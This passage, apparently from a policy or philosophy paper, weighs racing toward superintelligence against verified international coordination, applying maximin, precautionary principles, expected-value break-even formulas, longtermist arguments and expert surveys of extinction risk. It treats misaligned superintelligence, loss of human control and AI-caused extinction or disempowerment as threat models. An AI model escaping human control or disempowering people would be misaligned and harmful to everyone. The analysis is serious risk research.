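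The race meets some of these conditions. Estimates of the risk differ enormously, and no one has a reliable way to decide between them. Almost everyone considers extinction unacceptable. People disagree more about whether it is a realistic outcome, but those who think it is can describe a mechanism and point to small examples of misaligned behaviour, so their claim has more support than the threat made by Pascal's mugger.

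The condition about gains is harder to satisfy. Someone content with the present world may care little about what superintelligence could add, but people who favour racing care a great deal about curing diseases and not living under a rival's control. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently, as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction might be such an outcome, but saying so assumes what the second step of the argument against racing was supposed to establish.

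The guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon uses maximin to defend precautions against climate catastrophe by comparing two worst cases. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people spend money on precautions that turn out not to have been needed. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and the planet becomes barely habitable or uninhabitable. If every country paused AI development and there turned out to be no danger, the result would be a larger version of Unnecessary Expenditure. A country that paused while its rival continued could permanently lose its independence, and its pause might not even prevent extinction. Gardiner's conditions therefore give much stronger support to a treaty with inspections that reliably catch cheating than to one country pausing alone.

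*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes between focusing on the worst case because the probabilities are uncertain and doing so as a policy of giving bad outcomes extra weight. If uncertainty is the reason, the case for maximin weakens as forecasts improve, and it could disappear if researchers learned to measure the risk. Better forecasts would not remove the extra weight given to bad outcomes, but that weight supports the strict claim only if it is unlimited.

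Minimax regret is another rule that works without probabilities. A government's regret in each scenario is how much better it could have done by choosing differently, and the rule picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Suppose coordinating is worth 20 whatever happens, while racing is worth 100 if superintelligence can be controlled and −1,000 if it cannot. The greatest regret is 80 from coordinating and 1,020 from racing, so the government coordinates. But if winning were worth 2,000, the greatest regret from coordinating would be 1,980, and the government would race. The decision therefore still depends on the value of winning, which the strict claim was meant to prevent.

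The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a well-known critic of strong precautionary principles, but he proposes one for catastrophic harm. Under his principle, when regulators cannot reliably judge how likely an activity is to cause a catastrophe, they should take special measures against the worst case, while still considering the costs and new dangers of those measures. This gives governments a good reason to fund alignment research and negotiate inspections even without an agreed estimate of the risk. A government that follows the principle could still reject a particular treaty if its costs were too high.

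### Extinction or domination

Some Cold War philosophers thought maximin was the wrong rule for choices where every option could end in disaster. Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, compares keeping a small nuclear arsenal with disarming unilaterally. Keeping the weapons meant a smaller chance of nuclear war, the graver disaster, while disarming meant a larger chance of Soviet domination. Nobody had the numbers to calculate expected values. Maximin would favour disarming even if nuclear war were very unlikely and domination nearly certain, as long as disarming ruled out nuclear war.

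Under Kavka's disaster avoidance principle, a government chooses the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. This requires much less information than calculating expected value, because people can often tell which of two dangers is more likely without knowing how likely either is. Kavka thought the principle favoured nuclear deterrence. But it makes sense only if the disasters are roughly comparably bad. Otherwise, it could favour accepting an extra 1% risk of death to avoid a 2% risk of losing a wallet.

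The philosopher Douglas Lackey came to the opposite conclusion by taking account of how bad each disaster would be. He writes in *Immoral Risks* that deterrence passes a utilitarian test only if it makes a two-sided nuclear war less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided nuclear attack would be after disarmament. He did not believe the difference was that large, so he rejected deterrence. Suppose the chance of a two-sided war under deterrence were 2% and the chance of a one-sided attack after disarmament were 20%. If these were the only disasters, Kavka's principle would favour deterrence, because 2% is less than 20%. Lackey's calculation multiplies the 2% risk by fifteen, which gives 30, so it favours disarmament.

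McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, takes a position between these two. He prefers a policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, as long as the increase is not much larger than the decrease and the policy has no other effects bad enough to outweigh the benefit. He considers nuclear war far worse than Soviet domination, above all because it could prevent future generations from existing. He concedes that his argument would be weaker if the risk of war were already very low, because disarmament could then reduce that risk only slightly, while the risk of domination could rise a great deal.

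To apply these views to superintelligence, we have to distinguish between stopping alone and coordinating. A country can rule out a two-sided nuclear war by giving up its own nuclear weapons, but it can't rule out extinction by stopping its own AI development, because its rival may carry on. The figures below are invented to show how the answers can differ, and they treat extinction and domination as separate outcomes.

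| | Race | Stop alone | Verified agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Chance of domination by a rival | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Chance of either disaster | 30% | 57% | 19% |
| Score if extinction counts fifteen times as much as domination | 170 | 155 | 75 |

Kavka's principle favours racing over stopping alone, because racing has a 30% chance of ending in disaster and stopping alone a 57% chance. With Lackey's factor of fifteen, stopping alone is slightly better than racing. McMahan's rule does not support stopping alone, because it lowers the chance of extinction by three percentage points but raises the chance of domination by thirty. Lexical priority for avoiding extinction would favour stopping alone even if domination were certain.

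All of these views except maximin favour the verified agreement, because it makes both extinction and domination less likely. Maximin cannot recommend it because extinction remains possible. If a rival is willing to sign and inspectors can detect violations, people can therefore agree to coordinate without settling how much worse extinction is than domination. They have to settle that if the rival refuses, because with these numbers, stopping alone is better than racing only if extinction is more than ten times as bad as domination.

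A government might try to deter its rival from racing by threatening to race too. Jonas's ban seems to rule this out, since the threat could lead to the gamble he prohibits. Kavka discusses the same problem for nuclear retaliation, which could kill millions of innocent people and perhaps everyone. Many philosophers have accepted that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. Kavka rejects this principle for some threats, because a sincere threat can prevent the situation that would call for carrying it out. He adds that a rational and morally good leader may be unable to form the intention to retaliate, and that a rival may discover a bluff. A leader who believed that racing would probably kill everyone would have trouble making a threat to race convincing.

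### When precaution forbids precaution

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson argued that a principle against risking catastrophe can defeat itself. If people must avoid anything that could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, they must stop burning fossil fuels because of climate change. But a sudden end to fossil fuels could conceivably wreck the world economy and lead to nuclear war, so the same principle also forbids them to stop. Sunstein makes a similar objection to strong precautionary principles, which he says would prohibit both regulating and not regulating.

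If any nonzero risk of extinction is enough to rule out racing, it also rules out every alternative. Martin Peterson formulated a precautionary rule that removes every option with a nonzero chance of an outcome below a certain level. If extinction is below that level, the rule removes racing. It also removes slower development, because a careful laboratory can still make a fatal mistake. An international halt could fail if someone builds a superintelligence in secret, and destroying every advanced computer chip could start a war. The government still has to do something, but the rule permits none of these options.

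Defenders of precaution have replied by limiting which threats count. David Resnik asks people to take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. To be plausible, a threat must have scientific arguments behind it, such as a known precedent or a good explanation of how the harm would occur. This excludes many of the far-fetched catastrophes that Manson's objection relies on, but not all very small risks, because Resnik allows that a threat can be plausible even if it is almost certain not to happen. Häggström's example of crossing a street has a precedent of sorts in Sarajevo, but crossing is still sensible because staying indoors for ever would be out of proportion to the risk.

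Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, under which a precaution is acceptable only if the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it. He would first decide what harm to prevent, then use the weakest standard of evidence that still lets some precaution pass the test. If more than one passes, he would choose the cheapest. Alan Randall similarly argues that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal, and that a precaution should not raise the overall threat.

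These replies defend a precautionary principle, but they don't show that any nonzero risk is enough to settle the choice. A government that follows Steel has to disregard some conceivable routes to extinction, or it could never sign a treaty. It can still count misaligned superintelligence as a serious threat and support inspections of data centres. It would find it harder to defend a treaty that relied on air strikes against a nuclear-armed country, because people already know how a war between nuclear powers could begin.

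## Finite losses and the size of risk that outweighs winning

If extinction is an enormous but finite loss, the choice between racing and coordinating turns on how much racing adds to the risk, how bad extinction would be, and how much a successful race would gain. Suppose a single government has to choose, and its probabilities already allow for what the rival is likely to do. Let r be the probability of extinction if the government races, and c the residual risk if it coordinates. Take as a baseline the world in which it coordinates and humanity survives. A race that humanity survives is better than the baseline by G, and extinction is worse than the baseline by L. The expected values are

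Racing: (1 − r) × G − r × L

Coordinating: −c × L

so coordinating is better if

(r − c) × L > (1 − r) × G

The left-hand side is the risk difference multiplied by the loss from extinction. The right-hand side is the gain from racing if humanity survives, multiplied by the chance of survival. The table keeps the residual risk at 4% and shows how large L must be relative to G for coordinating to be the better choice.

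| Extinction risk if racing | Risk difference | Coordinating is better if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 10 percentage points | 8.6 times G |
| 5% | 1 percentage point | 95 times G |
| 4.01% | 0.01 percentage points | about 9,600 times G |

Someone who thinks extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as missing the gains of a successful race should coordinate in the first two rows and race in the third. The strict claim requires coordinating at any risk difference above zero, however small. At a risk difference of one in a trillion, L would have to be almost a trillion times G to justify coordinating, and for any finite ratio of L to G, some risk difference is small enough to make racing better. The strict claim therefore holds only if L is infinite, which brings back the difficulties of an infinite loss.

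The one exception is when G is zero or negative. Any increase in risk then rules out racing, even if extinction is only a modest loss. Aguirre's argument that the race has no prize is an example.

### Counting only the people alive today

The simplest way to value the loss is to count present lives. If racing adds 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, the expected deaths among 8 billion people are 8 million. If it adds one percentage point, they are 80 million, so racing would have to do as much good as saving 80 million lives to make up for the risk. At 0.01 percentage points, saving 800,000 lives would be enough, and faster medical progress might well save that many.

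Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on saving lives. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, applies it to events that would kill at least five billion people. American agencies use evidence such as the extra wages that dangerous jobs offer to estimate how much people will pay for a slightly lower chance of dying. They convert this estimate into the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation put at $11.8 million in 2021, with a range starting at about $7 million.

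Shulman and Thornley propose that the United States spend less than $400 billion over a decade on nuclear, biological and AI safety, with at most about $10 billion going to AI. They think this would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, with a steep discount because the benefit arrives ten years later, saving those lives is worth $646 billion. On assumptions they find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Neither figure includes benefits to foreigners or to the distant future.

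The same method can put a dollar value on the extinction risk a race adds. Extinction would kill all 330 million Americans, so an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk means 330,000 expected American deaths, worth about $3.9 trillion at the department's main figure. A race that added this much risk and gained the country less than $3.9 trillion would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The method becomes unreliable for much larger risks. It would value an extra 10 percentage points at $390 trillion, far more than Americans own, and what people pay to avoid small risks is a poor guide to what they would pay to avoid large ones.

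For minute risks, the method gives a commonsense answer. A safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth about $94,000, even if every life on Earth is valued at the American figure. Lexical priority would justify spending $100 trillion on the same safeguard.

Shulman and Thornley also give countries a reason to share the cost of reducing the risk. On their most cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

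### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, the loss would be more than 10¹³ lives per second. If a future civilization used the stars to power computers that simulated human minds, it would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

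Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, although they seem to favor racing as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculates that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. He writes that for utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being, reducing such risks should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

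Even Bostrom's rate of exchange between risk and delay does not imply that any nonzero risk settles the question. At that rate, lowering the risk by one in a trillion is worth a delay of about nine hours.

In 2013 Bostrom gave a more cautious estimate that left out space settlement and simulated minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for 100 years, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives. A risk difference of 0.01 percentage points would amount to a trillion expected lives, over a hundred times the present population, and no benefit of racing to people now alive could outweigh that.

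Many people do not think it is a loss if possible people never exist. Bostrom considers a view that counts only people who already exist or will exist anyway. If none of them lives long enough to benefit from settling space, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which he considers a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be a high priority but would not decide everything.

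Shulman and Thornley think the argument from future generations justifies sacrifices too large for a democracy to adopt. It could justify paying researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies with very small risks, or cutting Social Security and medical care to fund sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. A government that tried this would lose most of its voters. Supporters of an AI treaty would probably do better to talk about the voters' own lives, which are reason enough for large sacrifices if the treaty would lower the risk by a percentage point or more.

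### Thorstad's corrections

The philosopher David Thorstad grants the utilitarian premises for the sake of argument and disputes the arithmetic. He points out in *High risk, low reward* that to have a billion-year future, humanity must survive every later century as well as this one. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, a civilization that survives this century can expect to last five centuries, including this one. If it went extinct now, humanity would lose those five centuries, rather than the 10 million in Bostrom's cautious estimate. At a risk of 0.1% per century, it would lose 1,000 centuries.

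Surprisingly, this means that people who think extinction is very likely in every century should think less is at stake in preventing it now. With only five centuries to lose, a race that made the coming century 10% better would be worth about two percentage points of extra risk. Economic growth raises the stakes, but less than one might expect. If the value of each century rises with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century, compared with a tenth as much without growth.

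Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives depends on humanity lasting a billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of that, humanity would have to cut the risk of extinction to roughly two in a million per century and keep it there for 10 million centuries. People alive today can do little about the risk in most of those centuries, and they may remove one danger but leave the rest. Thorstad also reworks a published estimate that spending on biosecurity could buy a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. With a 20% risk per century from all causes, the price rises to between $50 and $200. An agreement that made AI safe would likewise be worth less if a pandemic was likely to kill everybody soon afterwards.

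Reducing risk is again worth a great deal if the danger is high now but will soon pass, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. If the danger lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 160 centuries. The same cut is worth 3 centuries if the danger lasts for 20 centuries before dropping, and a tenth of a century if it lasts for 50. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and who should spend a great deal on staying alive until Monday. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

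Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon or so completely, because the technology of later centuries may be more destructive than ours. But he sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing the other risks, and that argument matters a great deal here.

That possibility is central to the reply in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. A constant risk is a reasonable model for asteroids, which threaten the Earth in every century. Superintelligence may be a danger that humanity faces only once, since it might be impossible to build, or people might survive its arrival and be safe from it afterwards. A benign system with a permanent advantage over its competitors could then suppress the other dangers. The essay puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at five or ten per cent. When a reader asked why the figure was not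 0.5% or 50%, the author said it was a subjective judgement.

A 5% chance that later risks fall restores most of Bostrom's conclusion. It gives 5 × 10¹⁴ expected future lives, so a risk difference of 0.01 percentage points still amounts to 50 billion expected lives. Thorstad is right that surviving this century does not guarantee a long future. But his model makes the loss small only if one is nearly certain that later risks will stay high, and it is hard to see what evidence about the next million years could justify that confidence.

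### If AI inherits the future

A minority thinks that human extinction would be a smaller loss because AI could carry on what people value. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988, and some utilitarians Hendrycks describes would be content with a universe of blissful AIs. Bostrom's larger estimate includes minds that run on computers, so anyone who accepts it has to explain why human survival is essential.

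Suppose AI successors would achieve 90% of the value that humanity would have achieved. The loss from extinction is then the other 10%, plus the lives of everyone alive today. If the future makes up nearly all of the loss, L is a tenth as large and the break-even risk difference is about ten times as high. But a tenth of 10¹⁶ lives is still 10¹⁵, so a 0.01-percentage-point difference in extinction risk amounts to 100 billion expected lives. The loss would be small only if the successors' future were almost as good as humanity's own, or better.

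There is little reason to expect a misaligned system to be a good successor to humanity. It might not be conscious, and it might fill the galaxy with machinery that no one is there to enjoy. A world that coordinates could also create happy digital minds later without killing anybody. The hope of good successors therefore makes losing the gamble less terrible at best, and isn't a reason to take the gamble now.

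### What a rival's victory would cost

For many people who favour racing, most of G comes from preventing a rival from winning. Aschenbrenner makes the military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's forces, swarms of autonomous drones, new weapons of mass destruction, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. He also expects robots to take over physical work, so that the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. He thinks that within a decade at most, the leading country could produce far more and much better weapons than its rivals.

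Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development but has a similar fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticizes a passage in which Amodei argues that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies try to prevent. Amodei adds that if those projects avoided the risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies". *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published by his company, Anthropic, likewise describes the party as the regime most able to "cement authoritarianism" with frontier AI.

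Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the lead at six to nine months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but even one year would exceed that lead by three to six months. His plan therefore requires China's cooperation at some point, and its last step is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

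A rival's victory can be compared with extinction by counting deaths. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, the worst crimes of twentieth-century totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people, and perhaps more than 100 million. Extinction today would kill about 8 billion, which is 80 times 100 million. By this measure, one extra percentage point of extinction risk would be worth accepting only if it lowered the chance of another such century by at least 80 percentage points. But counting deaths leaves out the terror in which many of the survivors lived, and the possibility that the next such regime would never end.

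A regime that never ended would be a loss of a different order. Let s be the share of the future's value that lasting domination by a rival would destroy, and let q be the number of percentage points by which racing lowers the probability of that domination. If winning has no other benefits, coordinating is better when

r − c > q × s

The size of the future does not affect the choice between a risk of extinction and a risk of permanent tyranny, because both disasters would last for all of it. The comparison is the same whether we use Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives or his figure of 10³⁸. Suppose racing lowers the chance of permanent tyranny by five percentage points. If tyranny would destroy half of the future's value, that reduction justifies up to 2.5 percentage points of extra extinction risk. If tyranny would destroy a tenth, the limit is half a percentage point.

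Reasonable people will choose very different values of s. Many who lived under Stalin or Mao presumably still thought their lives worth living, and a future full of such lives might be much better than extinction. But a regime could be so cruel that most people would have been better off never existing, in which case domination would be worse than extinction and s would be greater than 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark in *Against racing to AGI* that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive strategic advantage, but they leave this out of their comparison. Including it would make their case against racing even stronger.

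The philosopher William MacAskill gives lock-in a good deal of weight. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of something other than extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the mechanisms he proposes, which include institutions that AGI enforces, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings. He isn't confident that any of these will happen. His estimate covers lock-in by anyone, including whoever wins the race.

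### Whether domination could be reversed

Extinction is irreversible, whereas every empire so far has fallen or still could. In the online forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, one participant says most historians and political scientists would find the idea of a permanent world dictatorship far-fetched. Another replies that new technologies, such as radio and punch-card machines, made the totalitarian states of the twentieth century possible, and that later technologies might do more. Past dictators grew old, depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them, and had foreign enemies. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence, a much longer life and no rivals left might have none of these problems.

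If humanity's future would be very long, though, the regime would have to be almost perfectly stable for its harm to compare with extinction. With a 1% chance of collapse per century, it would last 100 centuries on average, which would be horrifying for the people living through it but is only a hundred-thousandth of a billion years. Thorstad's doubts about a billion safe years apply equally to a billion years of secure dictatorship. If humanity can expect only five more centuries, however, the same regime would probably last for the rest of history, and s could be large even though the regime was not permanent.

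### Whether a lead would bring domination

A rival would need a decisive strategic advantage to impose lasting rule on the world, and a lead in AI may not provide one. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories, and a company that leads in September may fall behind in October. Drones need minerals, energy, factories and trained engineers as well as AI. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other.

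Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point by imagining AI that advances through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that anyone will quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast AI could help build them.

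A large lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, while stopping the best-equipped state hackers requires the fifth. A rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once. A rival can also train its own system on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Chhabra thinks that without distillation the American lead could be close to 18 months, at least twice its current length. A rival that expected to lose might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

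The best answer to these doubts is that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that a few months' lead becomes an enormous difference in ability. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. If that continues, the six to nine months between two countries could mean the difference between level 15 and level 30.

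But faster progress also makes developers more likely to lose control of their AI, and a country that has lost control of its AI can't use it to dominate others. Bauschard accuses Amodei of forgetting this about China by assuming that its systems will obey their makers. That is not quite fair, since in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei mentions the alignment risks first and considers domination only if China avoids them. Still, anyone who thinks control is unlikely should also doubt that China would control its AI if it won, and should therefore think a Chinese victory less likely to end in domination and more likely to end in extinction.

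A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose there is a 40% chance that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that racing lowers the rival's chance of building it first by 30 percentage points. Suppose also that a victorious rival would have a 50% chance of imposing lasting rule, which would destroy half of the future's value. The product is 3 percentage points, which is the most extra extinction risk a government should accept to prevent the rival's domination. If the chance of a decisive advantage is 10% instead of 40%, the limit falls to 0.75 percentage points.

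The winner might also become a tyranny. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* recommends preventing democracies from turning autocratic as well as preventing autocracies from dominating the world. If racing makes the government's own side 30 percentage points more likely to win, but its own leaders would impose lasting rule one time in ten, the limit drops from 3 percentage points to 2.4. If a verified agreement would stop the rival from building superintelligence at all, racing would prevent no domination, and only its other benefits could outweigh the risk.

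## Estimates of the risk and how much racing adds to it

To use the break-even formula, a government needs to know how much racing adds to the risk of extinction, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate that. Researchers and company heads have mostly published estimates of the total risk, meaning the probability that advanced AI causes extinction or something nearly as bad, whatever course the world takes. These estimates show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that coordinating would help.

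### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues contacted the researchers in October 2023 and offered payment for replies, and 15% took part. To see how much the wording mattered, they randomly assigned most participants to one of three versions of the question about extinction.

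| Question | Number of answers | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| How likely is human inability to control future AI systems to cause the same outcome? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| How likely are future AI advances to cause that outcome within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |

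The average answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. On a broader question, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%.

The answers aren't quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the estimates for the second question should have been lower than those for the first, but they were higher. All three questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the figures include researchers who expect machines to take charge but leave humans alive, although the argument against racing is about extinction.

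Other groups have given very different answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% among people who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

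### Estimates from 2026

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. In a post that Smith reproduces, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving estimated the risk at about 50%, with no time limit, according to Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Klainerman also mentions Marcus Williams, who reportedly estimated 70% within three years without regulation or a slowdown.

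These numbers measure different things. Axios sets Dario Amodei's 25% beside Hubinger's estimate, but Amodei's figure was for things going very badly, which need not mean extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates of the danger that range from negligible (Yann LeCun) to almost certain disaster (Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people mean different things by "doom".

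Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks the alarm is irresponsible. Existing systems improve particular parts of themselves under human direction, and he sees no sign of a system that could keep improving by itself. He compares the problem with creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but cannot assemble them into a living cell. This is a reason to give a low probability for the next few years, but not zero, because he doesn't show that such a system is impossible.

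*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of putting the same survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Since the models learned from what people have written, their answers add little independent evidence.

### Why "not zero" says so little

The strict claim requires only a probability above zero, not any of these particular numbers. Someone who gives a claim about the world a probability of exactly zero can never learn that it is true, however strong the evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the old probability by a number that depends on how well the claim predicted the new evidence, and zero times any number is zero.

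In Grace and colleagues' survey, 64% of participants gave nonzero probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the other 36% gave zero to at least one. Most of that 36% probably meant a chance too small to bother with.

If almost everything has a probability above zero, a government learns almost nothing from being told that extinction from AI does too. Häggström's one in 10³⁰ for crossing a street is above zero, and so is MIRI's 90%. Extinction under a treaty also has a probability above zero, which is why treating extinction as an infinite loss could not show whether racing or coordinating is better.

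### Whether the numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers predict car accidents from records of earlier ones, and astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. But AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a tested theory of how a superintelligence would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers. They also doubt that forecasters who do well on ordinary questions have shown any skill at judging events this rare.

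There is plenty of evidence that estimates of the risk are unreliable. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers have a mixed record even in their own field. Participants in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey. This mistake shows that experts can badly misjudge AI, but it doesn't show whether their estimates of the risk of extinction are too high or too low.

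The wording of Grace's survey may also encourage alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and extinction was not the main answer, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two results are compatible, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

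Experts disagree about the risk partly because they think of AI differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about what happens once AI systems design their successors.

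A government cannot put off its decision until somebody finds a better way to estimate the risk. If it rejects every estimate and continues to race, it is acting as if the added risk were small enough to justify racing. Suppose it considers extinction 100 times as bad as missing the gains of a successful race, and that racing carries a 10% risk of extinction. Racing is then the better choice only if it adds less than 0.9 percentage points to the risk under coordination. A minister who approves the race is in effect betting that the added risk is below that figure, and voters can reasonably ask the minister to justify that bet.

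This reply shows that the decision needs weights, but it does not make the estimates more accurate. If the plausible values run from 0.01 to 10 percentage points, the range includes the break-even figure of 0.9, so the calculation can't settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. That is sensible advice for better cybersecurity or whistleblower protection, but it is less useful for deciding on a treaty to halt the most advanced AI, which is a good idea if the risk is large and a serious mistake if it is not.

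### The total risk and the risk difference

Even a perfect estimate of the total risk would not determine the risk difference. In the table, the risk from racing is always 10%, and the residual risk has three possible values. The expected deaths include only people alive today.

| Extinction risk if rivals coordinate | Risk difference | Expected deaths avoided | Coordinating is better if extinction is worse than missing the gains of racing by a factor of more than |
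|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 percentage point | 80 million | 90 |
| 5% | 5 percentage points | 400 million | 18 |
| 1% | 9 percentage points | 720 million | 10 |

Someone who thinks extinction is 50 times as bad as missing those gains should race in the first row and coordinate in the other two, although the risk from racing is the same in all three. People with very different estimates of the risk from racing can also have nearly the same reason to coordinate. If racing carries only a 1% risk but coordinating would remove it entirely, the factor is 99, close to the 90 in the first row. So a moderate sceptic who trusts treaties and a worried researcher who doesn't may agree on whether to race or coordinate.

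A threshold for the total risk can mislead for the same reason. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed national security leaders in 2026. According to its *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% judged that the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing to maintain American leadership. But if China would build the same systems anyway, giving up the lead might hardly change that probability.

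Researchers who model the race have to assume how much racing adds to the risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assign racing a 15% risk of catastrophe and give a pause the maximum level of safety. They base the 15% on expert surveys, including Grace's. But Grace and her colleagues did not ask about racing, and nobody in the surveys said that a pause would be perfectly safe, so the difference of 15 percentage points is an assumption. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses an 80% risk of catastrophe if both countries race and 6.7% if both keep to a two-year pause, but says these numbers are illustrative and not estimates.

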